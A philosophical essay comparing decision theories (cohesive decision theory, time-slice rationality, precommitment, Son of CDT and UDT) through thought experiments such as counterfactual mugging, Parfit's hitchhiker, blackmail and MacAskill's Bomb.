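
Meacham's cohesive decision theory tells an agent to perform the act she would have bound herself to perform if she had been able to. She evaluates each comprehensive strategy CS by

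> CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w),

where the sum is over possible worlds w, iu(w) is the utility she initially gives to w, and ic(w : CS) is the probability she initially gives to w on the supposition that she follows CS. Causal and evidential versions of the theory interpret that supposition differently. She then does what the best strategy prescribes for the decision problem she is in. As in UDT, what she has learned affects which decision problem that is, but not her ranking of the strategies.

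Wei Dai has noted that this is close to the original UDT. One difference is that UDT also treats the agent as an algorithm, which may run or be predicted in several places. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which defends FDT, lists Meacham among those who had already proposed related ideas.

Cohesive decision theory permits Eve to stop after a hundred slices, since that strategy is worth almost 1, but Meacham concedes that it does not require her to stop. There is no best strategy, so many are permissible, and for any slice she is offered, some permissible strategy takes that slice and stops later. An Eve who picked a new permissible strategy at every offer could still take the whole apple. The theory no longer forces her into disaster, but to be sure of avoiding it she also has to stick to the strategy she chose. Theories on which a plan itself gives the agent a reason to carry it out can require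 her to stop, provided that she planned to.

The theory has other awkward results. Meacham describes an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at the bar but expects that she would start drinking there. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the theory she should go, even though she will probably drink. This is because the theory evaluates each strategy assuming that she will follow it.

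A commenter on *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* objects to comparisons of this kind. If an agent can decide to follow a new decision theory, the commenter asks, why assume that a CDT agent cannot bind herself by a mental act? Meacham would answer that his theory requires no special ability. Like CDT, it is a rule for choosing acts, and an agent can follow it without willpower, plans, foresight or any earlier commitment. This seems right about the rule, though a person who has always reasoned as CDT recommends may find it hard to refuse slice 101.

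### "She could not foresee it"

The same test applies to the defense that CDT's followers lose only in situations they did not foresee. An agent who had foreseen Omega's offer would have signed a contract, but she would have been in a different situation, just as an Eve who can bind herself is in a different situation from one who cannot. If Meacham is right about binding, lack of foresight excuses CDT only where no other theory could have done better without foresight.

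This excuse is weak for an agent who thought of strange offers but left them off her list because each was so unlikely. She had a probability for each offer, so she could have used either cohesive decision theory or UDT without a list.

The excuse is stronger for an agent who had never conceived of such an offer, because her initial probabilities may not cover it. Meacham considers interpreting these as the first probabilities she actually had, the probabilities she ought to have without any evidence, or the initial probabilities of an ideal agent in her position. On the first interpretation, cohesive decision theory may lack the probabilities it needs, in which case it helps her no more than CDT does. On the other two, it gives an answer, but she may have no way to find it. If no theory could have guided her, her loss doesn't count against any of them.

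Eve has no such excuse, because she knew every offer, every payoff and what she would do. Her loss is therefore better evidence against deciding slice by slice than the mugging is. She loses nine units for certain, whereas a person who refuses Omega on tails loses only in a course of events that did not happen. But Eve's case depends on an infinite series of offers that nobody will receive. Arntzenius and colleagues regard banning such cases from decision theory as a last resort, and I would not rely much on a ban either, since the finite baseball bets raise the same question.

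### Answering only to one's present perspective

Anthony DiGiovanni argues for judging each choice separately. He draws on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, which treats a person now and the same person later as different decision-makers, even if they share values. The later self may need to coordinate with the earlier one, as she might with anyone else, but she has no duty to carry out the plan that looked best before. DiGiovanni therefore denies that rationality requires dynamic consistency, meaning that an agent's later choices should fit the plan she earlier judged best, and he accepts that two selves may each have chosen well even if their choices together produce a loss.

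A natural objection is that the earlier and later selves both want the million in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. DiGiovanni agrees, but he thinks that anyone who tells the later self to use a prior that is uncertain about what she can now see is assuming that updateless theories are correct. Meacham makes the opposite charge, that taking "reasonable" to mean maximising expected utility given one's current beliefs assumes that standard decision theory is correct. Demski made a similar charge about the mugging.

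DiGiovanni also discusses Joe Carlsmith's question about Parfit's hitchhiker. In the desert, the hitchhiker would happily rig up a bomb to blow off his arm if he failed to pay the driver, so why not skip the bomb and just pay? DiGiovanni responds with a case in which the hitchhiker's mother, who values his life as much as he does, finds him safe in the city. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to, because her son is already safe, and DiGiovanni thinks the hitchhiker's later self is in the same position.

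People often keep ordinary resolutions, but DiGiovanni argues that these usually change what the later self wants. Someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym may find it easier to exercise than to go home, and someone who promised to keep a secret would feel guilty about telling it. He doubts that resolving to take one box would make a person feel worse about taking both when she can see the money. He thinks an earlier self who can bind a later one should do so, but that no updateless theory is needed to explain why.

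*Coherent care* replies that it is useful to ask what advice to give someone at the moment of decision, but a mistake to treat a decision problem as nothing more than that moment. Satan's Apple raises a different problem for DiGiovanni's view. He argues that a person's different selves have no privileged perspective to share because they have different evidence, but Eve's evidence hardly changes from one offer to the next. All her selves agree that stopping after a hundred slices is far better than taking them all, and none of them has learned anything that would make the plan look worse. DiGiovanni can still say, as Arntzenius and colleagues say about the advisors, that each self controls only one slice. But he then has to rely on that limited control alone, not on differences in evidence.

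### Rational acts and rational procedures

Perhaps the two sides are answering different questions. Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, suggests that decision theory should cover which choices are rational, while a separate theory should cover how to make one's future self choose irrationally when that is useful. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran writes that he has been hinting at this point in his papers on FDT, including a 2025 paper with Ben Levinstein and Ted Shear. He holds that CDT is right about which act is rational and FDT is right about which decision procedure is rational. Newcomb's problem shows that the rational procedure need not produce the rational act, though people expect it to. Easwaran compares this to the conflict between act utilitarianism, on which people should do whatever has the best consequences,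 and rule utilitarianism, on which they should follow the rules that have the best consequences.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, explains the difference by comparing decision theory to experimental science. A pharmacist tests a drug by varying the treatment and controlling for everything else. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers do better if we vary the act and hold the prediction fixed, while one-boxers do better if we vary the decision theory that people follow and let the predictor respond. The two tests also give different results for Eve. If we hold her other choices fixed, taking slice 37 gains her 1/2³⁷. But she ends up with −9 if she follows a theory that makes her take every slice, and with almost 1 if she follows one that makes her stop after a hundred.

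Separating the questions is most attractive where following the best procedure has a terrible result. In Schmied's version of a case by the philosopher Will MacAskill, you can see a live bomb in the left-hand box. You will burn to death if you take that box, or spend a few hours cleaning up glitter if you take the other. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there only if he predicted that you would avoid that box. Judged beforehand, a policy of taking the left-hand box even if you see a bomb saves you the cleaning almost every time, so FDT recommends it unless you consider burning to death more than a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleaning. Schmied points out that Meacham's theory implies that taking the bomb is rational. Easwaran can say that the procedure was the best one to have but that the act is still irrational.

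But a person facing the bomb, or slice 101, has to choose between two acts, and she can answer both questions correctly without knowing which to choose. Greene wants decision theorists to judge theories by their success, and so to treat the act that the most successful theory recommends as the rational one. Schmied recommends the same conduct under a different name, but thinks the reframing fails because it cannot avoid the metaphysical questions that FDT raises.

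It is also unclear whether any one procedure is the most successful. Schwarz describes a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if she finds that you would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes here, but committed one-boxers leave with $1,000 and committed two-boxers with $1,001,000. Like No-mega, the demon rewards people for how they would behave in a different situation, and Schwarz sees no reason to think that she is less likely to turn up than Newcomb's predictor. One of his readers replied that people constantly judge others' character to decide whether to trust them, whereas vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so everyday cases of trust may not have the structure of Newcomb's problem. This dispute doesn't arise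 in Satan's Apple, because nobody inspects Eve's character and her payoff depends only on which slices she takes.

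## One commitment meant to cover everything

A person who could imagine 10,000 strange offers had no reason to spend $1 on a commitment for each, but she would gladly have bought one commitment that covered them all. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) calls this a meta-commitment. Nobody knows in advance which decision problems she will face, so she commits to act in each one as she would have wanted to commit to acting if she had known about it at the time. Schmied calls his version the great commitment. He argues that since everyone agrees it sometimes helps to have precommitted, we may as well commit now to whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to, and work out the details later.

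Nobody has to give up her theory first. CDT and EDT both recommend the commitment for the same reasons that they recommend signing Nesov's contract before the toss, so an agent who follows either has a reason to make it as early as possible. Decision theorists call the agent who results from this "Son of X", where X is the theory she started with. Son of CDT would pay Omega after tails, although CDT would not. (Predictions made before the commitment are a separate difficulty, on which Son of CDT and Son of EDT disagree.)

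The 2023 post compares this reason for acting like an updateless agent with three others: caring about worlds that did not happen, suspecting that one is inside the predictor's simulation, and finding fault with every other theory. It treats the meta-commitment as relatively unproblematic, except that it cannot justify ignoring anything the agent already knew when she made it. If Omega asks for $100 before she has committed to anything, committing on the spot gives her no reason to pay. The proposal therefore gives the person in Nesov's story a reason to pay only if she had some such thought before the coin landed, though it need not have been about coins or Omega.

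### From a surprise to an act

Suppose she made the commitment years ago and now meets something she never imagined. To act on it, she has to do five things:

1. Recognise that the commitment covers the situation.
2. Reconstruct her earlier standpoint.
3. Assign probabilities, from that standpoint, to the ways the situation could have gone.
4. Find the policy with the highest expected value by those probabilities.
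5. Carry out the act that the policy gives.

The wording of the commitment leaves something open at every step.

In one of Schmied's stories, the narrator recognises that his commitment applies because Omega has been predicting him. One reader asked why that should be enough. The test is also too narrow, because Eve needs a commitment in Satan's Apple even though nobody predicts her choices. It is safer for the commitment to cover every choice and agree with her usual theory wherever her earlier self would not have objected. But then she would have to work out what her earlier self would have thought of every choice, even trivial ones. As Will MacAskill says of decision theories in general in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), no human brain could run the calculations at every moment, and people get by on rough rules. In practice she needs a cue, such as noticing that she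 is about to do something she would earlier have paid to rule out.

The earlier standpoint needs a date, because the date can change the answer. Suppose she commits in March. Omega tosses its coin in May, and in June she hears that it came up tails, without learning what it was for. In July Omega explains the game and asks for $100. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 given what she knew in March, but −$100 given what she knew on the eve of Omega's visit. The 2023 post sets the date at the moment of commitment, so she should pay. A reader of Schmied's post suggested imagining a commitment made at any time before the first experience that revealed the problem, which allows both answers here.

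The probabilities matter most when the stranger might be lying. Anyone can say that he is Omega and that the coin came up tails. Suppose she would have judged in March that f frauds tell this story for every genuine Omega. A policy of paying everyone who tells it gains $4,950 for the genuine game and loses $100 to each fraud, so it is worth having only if f is below 49.5. On any ordinary view of strangers who ask for money, f is much larger, so under the commitment she keeps her $100. If she announces her commitment, f will probably rise.

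A policy can take account of what one learns later, though it is easy to misread the search for one as an instruction to ignore new information. MacAskill gives the example of choosing between two sandwiches. He used to think he preferred avocado, but he has since tasted both and prefers hummus. He argues that a rule that maximises expected utility by the prior absurdly makes him eat avocado. Abram Demski replied that a policy gives an act for each state of information, and that "eat whichever I turn out to like" beats "eat avocado regardless" even by the old beliefs. The earlier self wants the later one to use what she learns, except where being someone who would use it makes things worse for the earlier self.

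Carrying out the act is more a psychological matter than a logical one, and it is the hardest step for anyone but a machine.

### Blackmail for $100

Three problems illustrate the calculation. In the table, a blackmailer predicts with 99% accuracy and has found a secret whose exposure would be as bad for the victim as losing $5,000. The hitchhiker's figures are the same as before, with death counted as a loss of $1,000,000.

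| Problem | Policy | Expected loss, judged beforehand | Loss once she is in the situation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blackmail | Pay if threatened | $99 | $100 |
| Blackmail | Refuse if threatened | $50 | $5,000 |
| Hitchhiker | Pay in town | $10,990 | $1,000 |
| Hitchhiker | Refuse in town | $990,000 | $0 |
| Bomb | Take the safe box on seeing a bomb | About $100 | $100 |
| Bomb | Take the bomb | $10⁻¹⁸ | $1,000,000 |

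In every pair, the policy that does better beforehand does worse once the moment comes.

In Schmied's blackmail case, Omega knows something embarrassing about a person and will publish it unless she pays $100. Making the threat costs Omega a little, so it threatens only people it predicts will pay. She has never thought about blackmail. When she reconstructs her earlier standpoint, she finds that someone who pays almost always receives the threat and loses 0.99 × $100 = $99 on average. Someone who refuses receives it only when Omega makes a mistake, and loses 0.01 × $5,000 = $50 on average. So she refuses, and Omega publishes the secret.

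She doesn't need to know how likely she was to meet a blackmailer, because that probability multiplies both losses equally. Rare offers no longer have to be left off her list, since their rarity mattered only when she had to make a separate commitment for each one.

Refusing is better only if Omega is right more than about 98% of the time. If exposure were as bad as losing $50,000, the threshold would be 99.8%, and at 99% accuracy the commitment would require her to pay. It would also require her to pay an ordinary criminal who threatens everyone whose secrets he finds, because her policy doesn't affect whether he threatens her. The commitment therefore requires her to refuse a blackmailer who can predict her response accurately enough, but not every blackmailer.

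In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a harsher version in which someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable though not infallible, and the victim will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane for her to refuse. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed, but she is already being blackmailed, so she can no longer avoid the threat. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the commitment requires her to refuse only if the blackmailer errs less than about once in a million cases. That makes the advice less reckless than it sounds, but it doesn't answer Schwarz, who objects to counting the avoided threats at all and would say the same about a blackmailer who errs once in a billion cases.

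### At the cash machine

The hitchhiker is now in town, at the machine. She would rather keep her $1,000, and the driver cannot make her pay. Under the commitment, she evaluates the choice from a time before the ride, when paying was the better policy by $979,010.

Her choice of earlier time makes little difference. At home, where she put the chance of such a breakdown at one in a million, the two policies would have cost about one cent and 99 cents. The ranking changes only if she takes into account that she has arrived. The vagueness about dates does no harm here, unlike in the case of the coin she read about in June.

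It matters more when the traveller actually made the commitment. Schmied's traveller is relieved at the machine that he made the great commitment before he went into the desert. He could also have made it in the desert, as long as it was before the driver judged him. Parfit's traveller could not simply decide to pay, but a general commitment would be enough if he could make one that lasted and the driver could see it in his face. If he first thinks of making the commitment in town, it gives him no reason to pay for this ride.

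The same commitment makes a person pay the driver and refuse the blackmailer. Both choose only people who would pay, the driver to help them and the blackmailer to threaten them. A simpler rule such as "honour every demand" or "never pay for what is already settled" would get one of the two cases wrong.

### Bomb

MacAskill designed Bomb to make this way of choosing look as bad as possible. In his original version, taking the safe box, Right, means paying $100 instead of spending hours cleaning up glitter. The predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, died long ago. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted that the agent would take Right, and otherwise left it empty. She also left a note saying that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will respond to the agent's choice.

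As one reader pointed out, MacAskill does not say what the simulated agent saw when the predictor ran its simulation. If it saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left regardless of the agent's policy about bombs, so an agent who sees a bomb knows the predictor has made a mistake. She should then take Right, which UDT also recommends. The case is a problem only if the predictor worked out what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, as Schmied's version specifies.

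Let H be the harm of burning, C the cost of the safe box, and ε the error rate of 10⁻²⁴. An agent whose policy is to take Left on seeing a bomb will find one only if the predictor errs, so her expected loss is εH. An agent whose policy is to take Right will almost always find a bomb and pay, for an expected loss of (1 − ε)C. Taking Left is the better policy when

> εH < (1 − ε)C, that is, when H/C < (1 − ε)/ε ≈ 10²⁴.

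If C is $100, the earlier self would prefer a policy of taking Right only if burning were worse than losing $10²⁶. Someone who says no sum of money could compensate for burning can avoid the conclusion, but only if she would also refuse to cross a road to collect $100.

MacAskill thinks that Bomb refutes FDT. He appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each act will bring should choose the act with the best outcome. That seems hard to deny in Bomb, where one of the outcomes is being burned. But the hitchhiker at the cash machine is also certain what each act will bring, so by the same principle she should keep the fare. Anyone who rejects the great commitment in Bomb on this ground has to reject it in her case too. MacAskill accepts this, and separates the question of what to do from the question of what kind of person to be. He does so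 with what he calls global causal decision theory, which applies CDT to characters and rules as well as acts. On this theory, refusing to pay the driver can be the right act even when it is best to be someone who pays.

Demski argues that any statement of a decision problem should include a way of putting agents into it. The description of Bomb includes a predictor and an error rate, so it already implies how often each kind of agent faces a bomb, and Demski thinks it fair to judge agents by how they do across all those cases. MacAskill can reply that the agent in front of the bomb is choosing only for the case it is in. This is the same dispute as the one about the mugging, but with higher stakes.

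The case for a policy of taking Left depends mostly on the predictor's extremely low error rate. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, Right becomes the better policy once the predictor errs more than about once in 10,000 times. A modest doubt about the story also makes Right better. Suppose the agent would have estimated beforehand that one in 1,000 people who set up such boxes plants a bomb whatever he predicts. A policy of taking Left then costs her about $1,000 in expectation, and a policy of taking Right about $100. Nobody could check an error rate of one in a trillion trillion by experience, so a real person who had made the great commitment would almost certainly have to take Right. Schmied says that anyone who found herself in this position should wonder whether she had gone mad. MacAskill stipulates that his agent has no such doubts, so for her the commitment does mean taking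 the bomb.

### Older dispositions

Philosophers had proposed general dispositions like this long before. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier defends constrained maximisation. A constrained maximiser keeps her side of a mutually beneficial arrangement with people she expects to keep theirs, even when she could gain by cheating. With everyone else she pursues her own advantage. Gauthier argues that such people do better because others can partly tell who they are, and offer them arrangements that a cheat would not get. In his review of FDT, Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't mention how closely their theory resembles Gauthier's.

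A constrained maximiser need not have foreseen a particular arrangement to honour it, so her disposition covers a deal with a stranger she never imagined meeting in a desert. But it covers only arrangements that benefit both sides, as the ride benefits the driver and the hitchhiker. A blackmail victim gains nothing from dealing with the blackmailer, and the predictor in Bomb is dead. On Gauthier's definition, a constrained maximiser has no arrangement to honour in either case and would do what is best for her at the time.

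Edward McClennen's resolute choice depends more on foresight. A resolute agent adopts a plan and carries it out because she adopted it, even when she would now prefer something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, a problem well suited to such an agent. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He cannot feel the difference between adjacent settings, so each step looks worth taking, but the highest settings are agony. If he resolves at the start to stop at setting 50 and does so, he avoids the agony. But he knew about every setting from the beginning, and his plan would not cover an offer that nobody had mentioned.

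McClennen did not claim to have solved that problem. In *Connections* (2012), the online edition of a late chapter from his 1990 book, he says his target is very specific, namely the inconsistency over time that troubles agents whose preferences do not fit expected utility theory. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, suggests more broadly that if rational agents can be resolute, using penalties and locked doors may be a needlessly roundabout way to keep to a plan. Only people who are irrationally irresolute would then need them. She also notes that suitable devices can be hard to identify or obtain. A resolute agent could therefore keep each commitment without such devices, but would still have to think of the commitment first.

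In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman describes plans as deliberately incomplete. Someone who plans to spend Saturday in Lisbon can decide later how to get there. If an unexpected strike stops the trains, the plan still gives her a reason to look for a bus. Bratman's account covers unforeseen obstacles to an end she has already chosen, but when Omega asks for $100, she has no earlier end at stake. The great commitment resembles a Bratman plan that leaves almost everything open and settles only how she will decide the rest.

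Schmied argues that dispositions and rules are "leaky human approximations" of updatelessness, because a truly updateless agent works out in each situation what it would have been right to precommit to. He concedes that he has not fully read Gauthier, McClennen or Bratman. His criticism applies to McClennen, whose agent needs a plan. It is only half right about Gauthier, whose disposition applies to new cases but gives no guidance in many kinds of them. It is strongest against MacAskill's global theory. If a person uses her current beliefs to evaluate her dispositions after Omega has told her the coin landed tails, being disposed to pay looks like a way to lose $100. Under the great commitment, she evaluates them again using her earlier beliefs.

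A reader replied to Schmied on behalf of Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, which judges a disposition from a "critical point" in the agent's past. The agent asks whether an ideally rational agent with the information she had then would have adopted the disposition to pay, so she need never have considered the case herself. Schmied answered that someone with many separate dispositions will still lack one for any situation she failed to anticipate. The reader suggested a single disposition with its critical point at the beginning of time, but thought nobody could adopt it, because nobody could consider every path the universe might have taken. Schmied said that the agent need only work out whether the disposition applies once she is in a situation. The reader's proposal and Schmied's then differ in little but vocabulary.

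### Whether the commitment says anything

Schmied calls the great commitment tautologically good, since by definition it is good to commit to whatever it would have been good to commit to. The worry is that nobody can act on a tautology. "Whatever I would have wanted" has no content until someone specifies when, and with which probabilities and values.

It can lack an answer even after all three are settled. The *Dynamic Choice* entry describes Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by more than a dollar. He owns C and has $100. Three trades at $1 each leave him with C and $97. If the offers took him by surprise, a general commitment could have prevented the loss, but there is none that he would have wanted to make, because for each policy there is another that he prefers. Before the first offer, he would have preferred stopping after one trade to making none, stopping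 after two to stopping after one, making all three to stopping after two, and making none to making all three.

Demski's account of UDT defines the right policy, for agents with coherent preferences, as the one with the highest expected value under the agent's own prior. He thinks this is clear enough for a single player with a well-specified problem, but grants that it does not settle games between several players or uncertainty about mathematics. The definition also requires a prior that includes the situation, and a person who had never conceived of that situation may not have had one.

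One reader objected that the commitment is not even a safe tautology, because someone could always set up a situation that punishes people for having made it. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* answers such cases with an appeal to symmetry, and argues that critics would never hold any other way of making decisions to the same standard. This is partly fair, since someone could equally punish people for following CDT. But the appeal to symmetry works only if the agent has no reason to expect one kind of punishment more than the other, so the argument again depends on her prior.

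The objection is strongest where reasonable standpoints disagree. For the hitchhiker, the answer is the same from every date before her arrival, so she can act on the commitment without having defined it precisely. But for the coin that she read about in June and the choice between Omega and No-mega, she has committed to follow the result of a calculation and must still choose which calculation to use.

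Schmied says that he left the commitment vague on purpose. When a critic worried about locking in a bad commitment by mistake, he replied that nobody should fear having signed up to something crazy, because they can always decide later that they never meant anything like that. This reassurance creates a bigger problem than he admits. Giving away $1,000 for nothing also looks crazy to the hitchhiker once she is at the cash machine. If she is someone who would then decide that she never meant it, a perceptive driver will see this in the desert and leave her there. Vagueness is harmless if she resolves it as her earlier self would have wanted, but she isn't committed to anything if she can reinterpret the commitment whenever it hurts.

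### Resolving is not binding

Even a perfectly defined commitment must still hold when the agent needs it. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz considers the suggestion, which Wolfgang Spohn endorses, that people should bind themselves to one-boxing before they have any reason to expect Newcomb's problem. He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that an ideally rational agent would bind herself if she knew about the problem before the prediction. Without that knowledge, he thinks, nobody can say whether binding would leave her better off, since she might face Newcomb's Revenge instead. The suggestion also assumes that she can bind herself. To do so in his sense, she must make it certain that her later self will act without deciding, and it isn't obvious that a person who says "from now on I will do what I would have committed to" has done that. When the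 time comes, she can still ask whether to go on, and according to both CDT and EDT she should stop.

Wei Dai raised a related complaint about Schmied's talk of making one's future self choose irrationally. Dai did not want to concede that such choices are irrational until someone had ruled out a better account of rationality, on which people should do what is rational every time. The wording matters in practice because an agent needs something to make her pay if she thinks paying is irrational, but not if she thinks it is rational.

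Schmied thinks the push to keep a commitment is psychological. People tell themselves in the evening to get up early, and this sometimes gets them out of bed when they don't feel like it. He argues that brains are physical systems and that thinking can change what they later do. He describes the great commitment as an attachment to acting correctly, something like loyalty to one's past self, and treats its strength as an empirical question. One reader reported that part of his mind had begun trying to make the commitment while another part was screaming that doing so without thinking would be stupid.

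If an attachment is what makes an agent keep a commitment, it may do so by changing what she wants. Pruss (2015) argues that even a perfectly rational agent can have good reason to arrange punishments for herself, since a person who would suffer for giving in is a poor target for blackmail. A commenter, Heath White, traced the basic logic to the economist Thomas Schelling in the 1960s and observed that guilt and other people's disapproval already punish those who break commitments. Pruss meant, more directly, that failing to keep a commitment is itself a way of being worse off.

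Schwarz prefers this route too. He would give an agent pride instead of a new decision theory. She would then rather see her secret published than submit, so she could refuse the blackmailer while following CDT. But pride is less discriminating than the great commitment. It makes her refuse the criminal who threatens everyone, where refusing costs her $5,000 to save $100, and it doesn't help her when she faces two full boxes. Schwarz accepts the second limitation because he thinks such boxes practically never turn up. A new desire would match the great commitment only if it were a desire to keep that commitment.

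The table shows how strong the commitment would have to be. At the cash machine, breaking it must feel worse than losing $1,000. Under blackmail it must outweigh $4,900, the difference between exposure and payment, and in front of the bomb it must outweigh $999,900 and the fear of fire. Several of Schmied's readers said they could not go that far. One would pay a few hundred dollars for the sake of a past self, or forgo a larger sum that he did not need to live on, but would not burn to death, and accepted that he would probably have to clean up some glitter. A limit fixed in advance keeps the commitment intact at the cash machine, whereas Schmied's other answer, that one can decide afterwards what the commitment meant, would undo it there. A predictor would foresee that this reader will take the safe box, and taking it would cost him $100 in MacAskill's version, but the driver in the desert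 would still see that he is going to pay.

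## A prediction made before the commitment

Suppose a person knows exactly what her general-purpose commitment requires and will keep it no matter what. The commitment can still fail to help if Omega made its prediction before she committed. This is easiest to see with an agent who can rewrite how she makes decisions, as a programmer edits a program, because then there is no doubt that she will keep the commitment.

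Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a page from an online reference site, describes an agent who has always followed CDT and gains this ability at 7 a.m. She doesn't know which problems she will meet later in the day. She does know that Omega may examine her brain, and that it may have done so already. She has three options:

- **No change.** She goes on following CDT.
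- **Partial rewrite.** She becomes an agent who selects policies, except that she treats any prediction based on information from before 7 a.m. as a fixed fact.
- **Full rewrite.** She becomes an agent who selects policies without exception.

Take Newcomb's problem with a predictor, Omega, that is right 99% of the time. In one version, Omega scans the agent at 8 a.m. and fills box B or leaves it empty based on its prediction. In the other, Omega did this at 6 a.m., having foreseen that she would be able to rewrite herself and what she would do with that ability. Let q be the probability she assigns at 7 a.m. to box B being full in the second version. She values her options as follows.

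| Option | Omega fills the box at 8 a.m. | Omega filled the box at 6 a.m. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | $11,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Partial rewrite | $990,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Full rewrite | $990,000 | q × $1,000,000 |

If she changes nothing, Omega will scan a two-boxer at 8 a.m., and her expected payoff will be the usual $11,000. Either rewrite makes her a one-boxer before the scan, which causes Omega to predict one-boxing and raises her expected payoff to $990,000. Even Schwarz, who defends two-boxing, calls it uncontroversial to commit at this stage. Rewriting also keeps her from later wanting to undo her commitment. Arbital describes a CDT agent who pays $100 to have an assistant threaten to shoot her unless she leaves box A behind, and who would later pay another $100 to send the assistant away.

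In the other column, q is the same in every row because Omega filled the box an hour ago, so the full rewrite would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing. The partial rewrite is at least as good as the alternatives in both columns, so she chooses it.

Suppose she expects to meet one of the two versions, thinks them equally likely, and sets q at 0.5. She then values the partial rewrite at $745,500 and the full rewrite at $745,000, so she turns down the full rewrite over a $500 difference. But Omega was just as accurate at 6 a.m. as it will be at 8 a.m. Agents who choose the partial rewrite find the earlier box full only 1% of the time, so they average $11,000 from it, while agents who choose the full rewrite average $990,000. Across both versions, agents average $500,500 with the partial rewrite and $990,000 with the full rewrite.

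If she follows CDT, she can't count Omega's foresight as a reason to choose the full rewrite, even though she wants money and can see that the second group gets more of it. If she did count it, she would have had no trouble with Newcomb's problem in the first place.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe two offers that help to explain the CDT agent's reasoning. The first would bind her to take one box, starting before the predictor makes a prediction. The second would bind her not to smoke, in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. She would eagerly accept the first offer but reject the second, because giving up smoking would not remove the lesion. At 7 a.m. she treats the 6 a.m. prediction as she would treat the lesion, as something correlated with her choice but not caused by it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is a mistake,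 because the prediction, unlike the lesion, came from modelling how the agent reasons.

The same cut-off appears when the agent faces a copy of herself. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a one-round prisoner's dilemma between them. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. If the agent can rewrite herself before the copying, she makes herself a cooperator, since the copy will inherit the change and 2 is better than 1. If her first chance comes after the copying, she has the same preferences but leaves herself a defector, because defecting gets her 1 more whatever the copy does. The copy has the same chance and reasons the same way, so each gets 1.

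### Son of CDT and Son of EDT

The partial rewrite produces the agent known as Son of CDT, who follows the policy whose adoption at the moment of the rewrite would have had the best effects. Son of EDT follows the policy whose adoption at that moment would have been the best news.

Son of EDT does not need an exception for earlier predictions, because a choice can be evidence about something that has already happened. At 7 a.m. an EDT agent sees that becoming a committed one-boxer would be strong evidence that the 6 a.m. box is full. This holds even if the boxes are transparent, as long as she has not looked yet. An early prediction is therefore enough to defeat Son of CDT's commitment, but Son of EDT's fails only if the agent already knew too much when she made it.

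The clock times are a simplification. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, such an agent acts as if she controls only things that are both logically correlated with her choices and causally downstream of her creation. If Omega fills the box at 9 a.m. using a scan from 6 a.m., the prediction still counts as early. So does a prediction made at noon by someone so far away that no signal from the rewrite could have reached him.

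Arbital adds that any agents Son of CDT builds will inherit the same cut-off, so the exception persists. She could delete the exception at 8 a.m. or in ten years, but by her own standard this would only lose her $1,000, because no later rewrite can affect what Omega did at 6 a.m. either.

An ordinary agent stops caring about a possible course of events once her observations rule it out. By rewriting herself, she can keep caring about possibilities that later observations will rule out. But Nesov objects that her successor still ignores counterfactuals that do not lie in the future of the rewrite. If she already knows that yesterday's coin came up tails, rewriting herself today does not make her care about what would have followed heads. "Future" is best understood here as what she has yet to learn. If a coin lands at 6 a.m. and she hears the result only at noon, the timing alone causes no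 difficulty for a rewrite at 7 a.m., because she still gives heads a probability of one half then.

### Three versions of the mugging

*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* applies these distinctions to the counterfactual mugging. In every version, the coin comes up tails and Omega asks for $100. The versions differ in how much had already happened when the agent made her commitment.

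| Agent | Prediction and coin result both come after the commitment | Only the prediction came before it | She already knew the result when she committed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDT | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Son of CDT | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Son of EDT | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| UDT | Pays | Pays | Pays |

The CDT agent in the top row never made the commitment, so the timing is irrelevant to her.

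Son of CDT pays if Omega had not yet made its prediction when the agent rewrote herself, because the rewrite then has the same effect as Nesov's contract and is worth $4,950. Suppose instead that Omega had already made its prediction, and let q be the probability that it predicted she would pay. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × q × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, and refusing is worth 0.5 × q × $10,000. Refusing is better by $50 whatever q is, so she becomes someone who refuses. If she also knew that the coin had come up tails, refusing would be better by $100.

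When only the prediction came before the commitment, Son of EDT calculates differently because, for her, q depends on which policy she adopts. With a reliable Omega, q is close to 1 if she adopts the policy of paying and close to 0 if she does not. The two policies are again worth about $4,950 and $0, so she pays. If she already knew the result, however, she refuses for the same reason as an ordinary EDT agent.

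UDT's entries are all the same because the theory's answer doesn't depend on when a commitment is made. The entries assume that the agent's prior leaves the coin's outcome uncertain. If someone built a UDT agent this morning and used everything known by then as her prior, she would refuse in the last column too.

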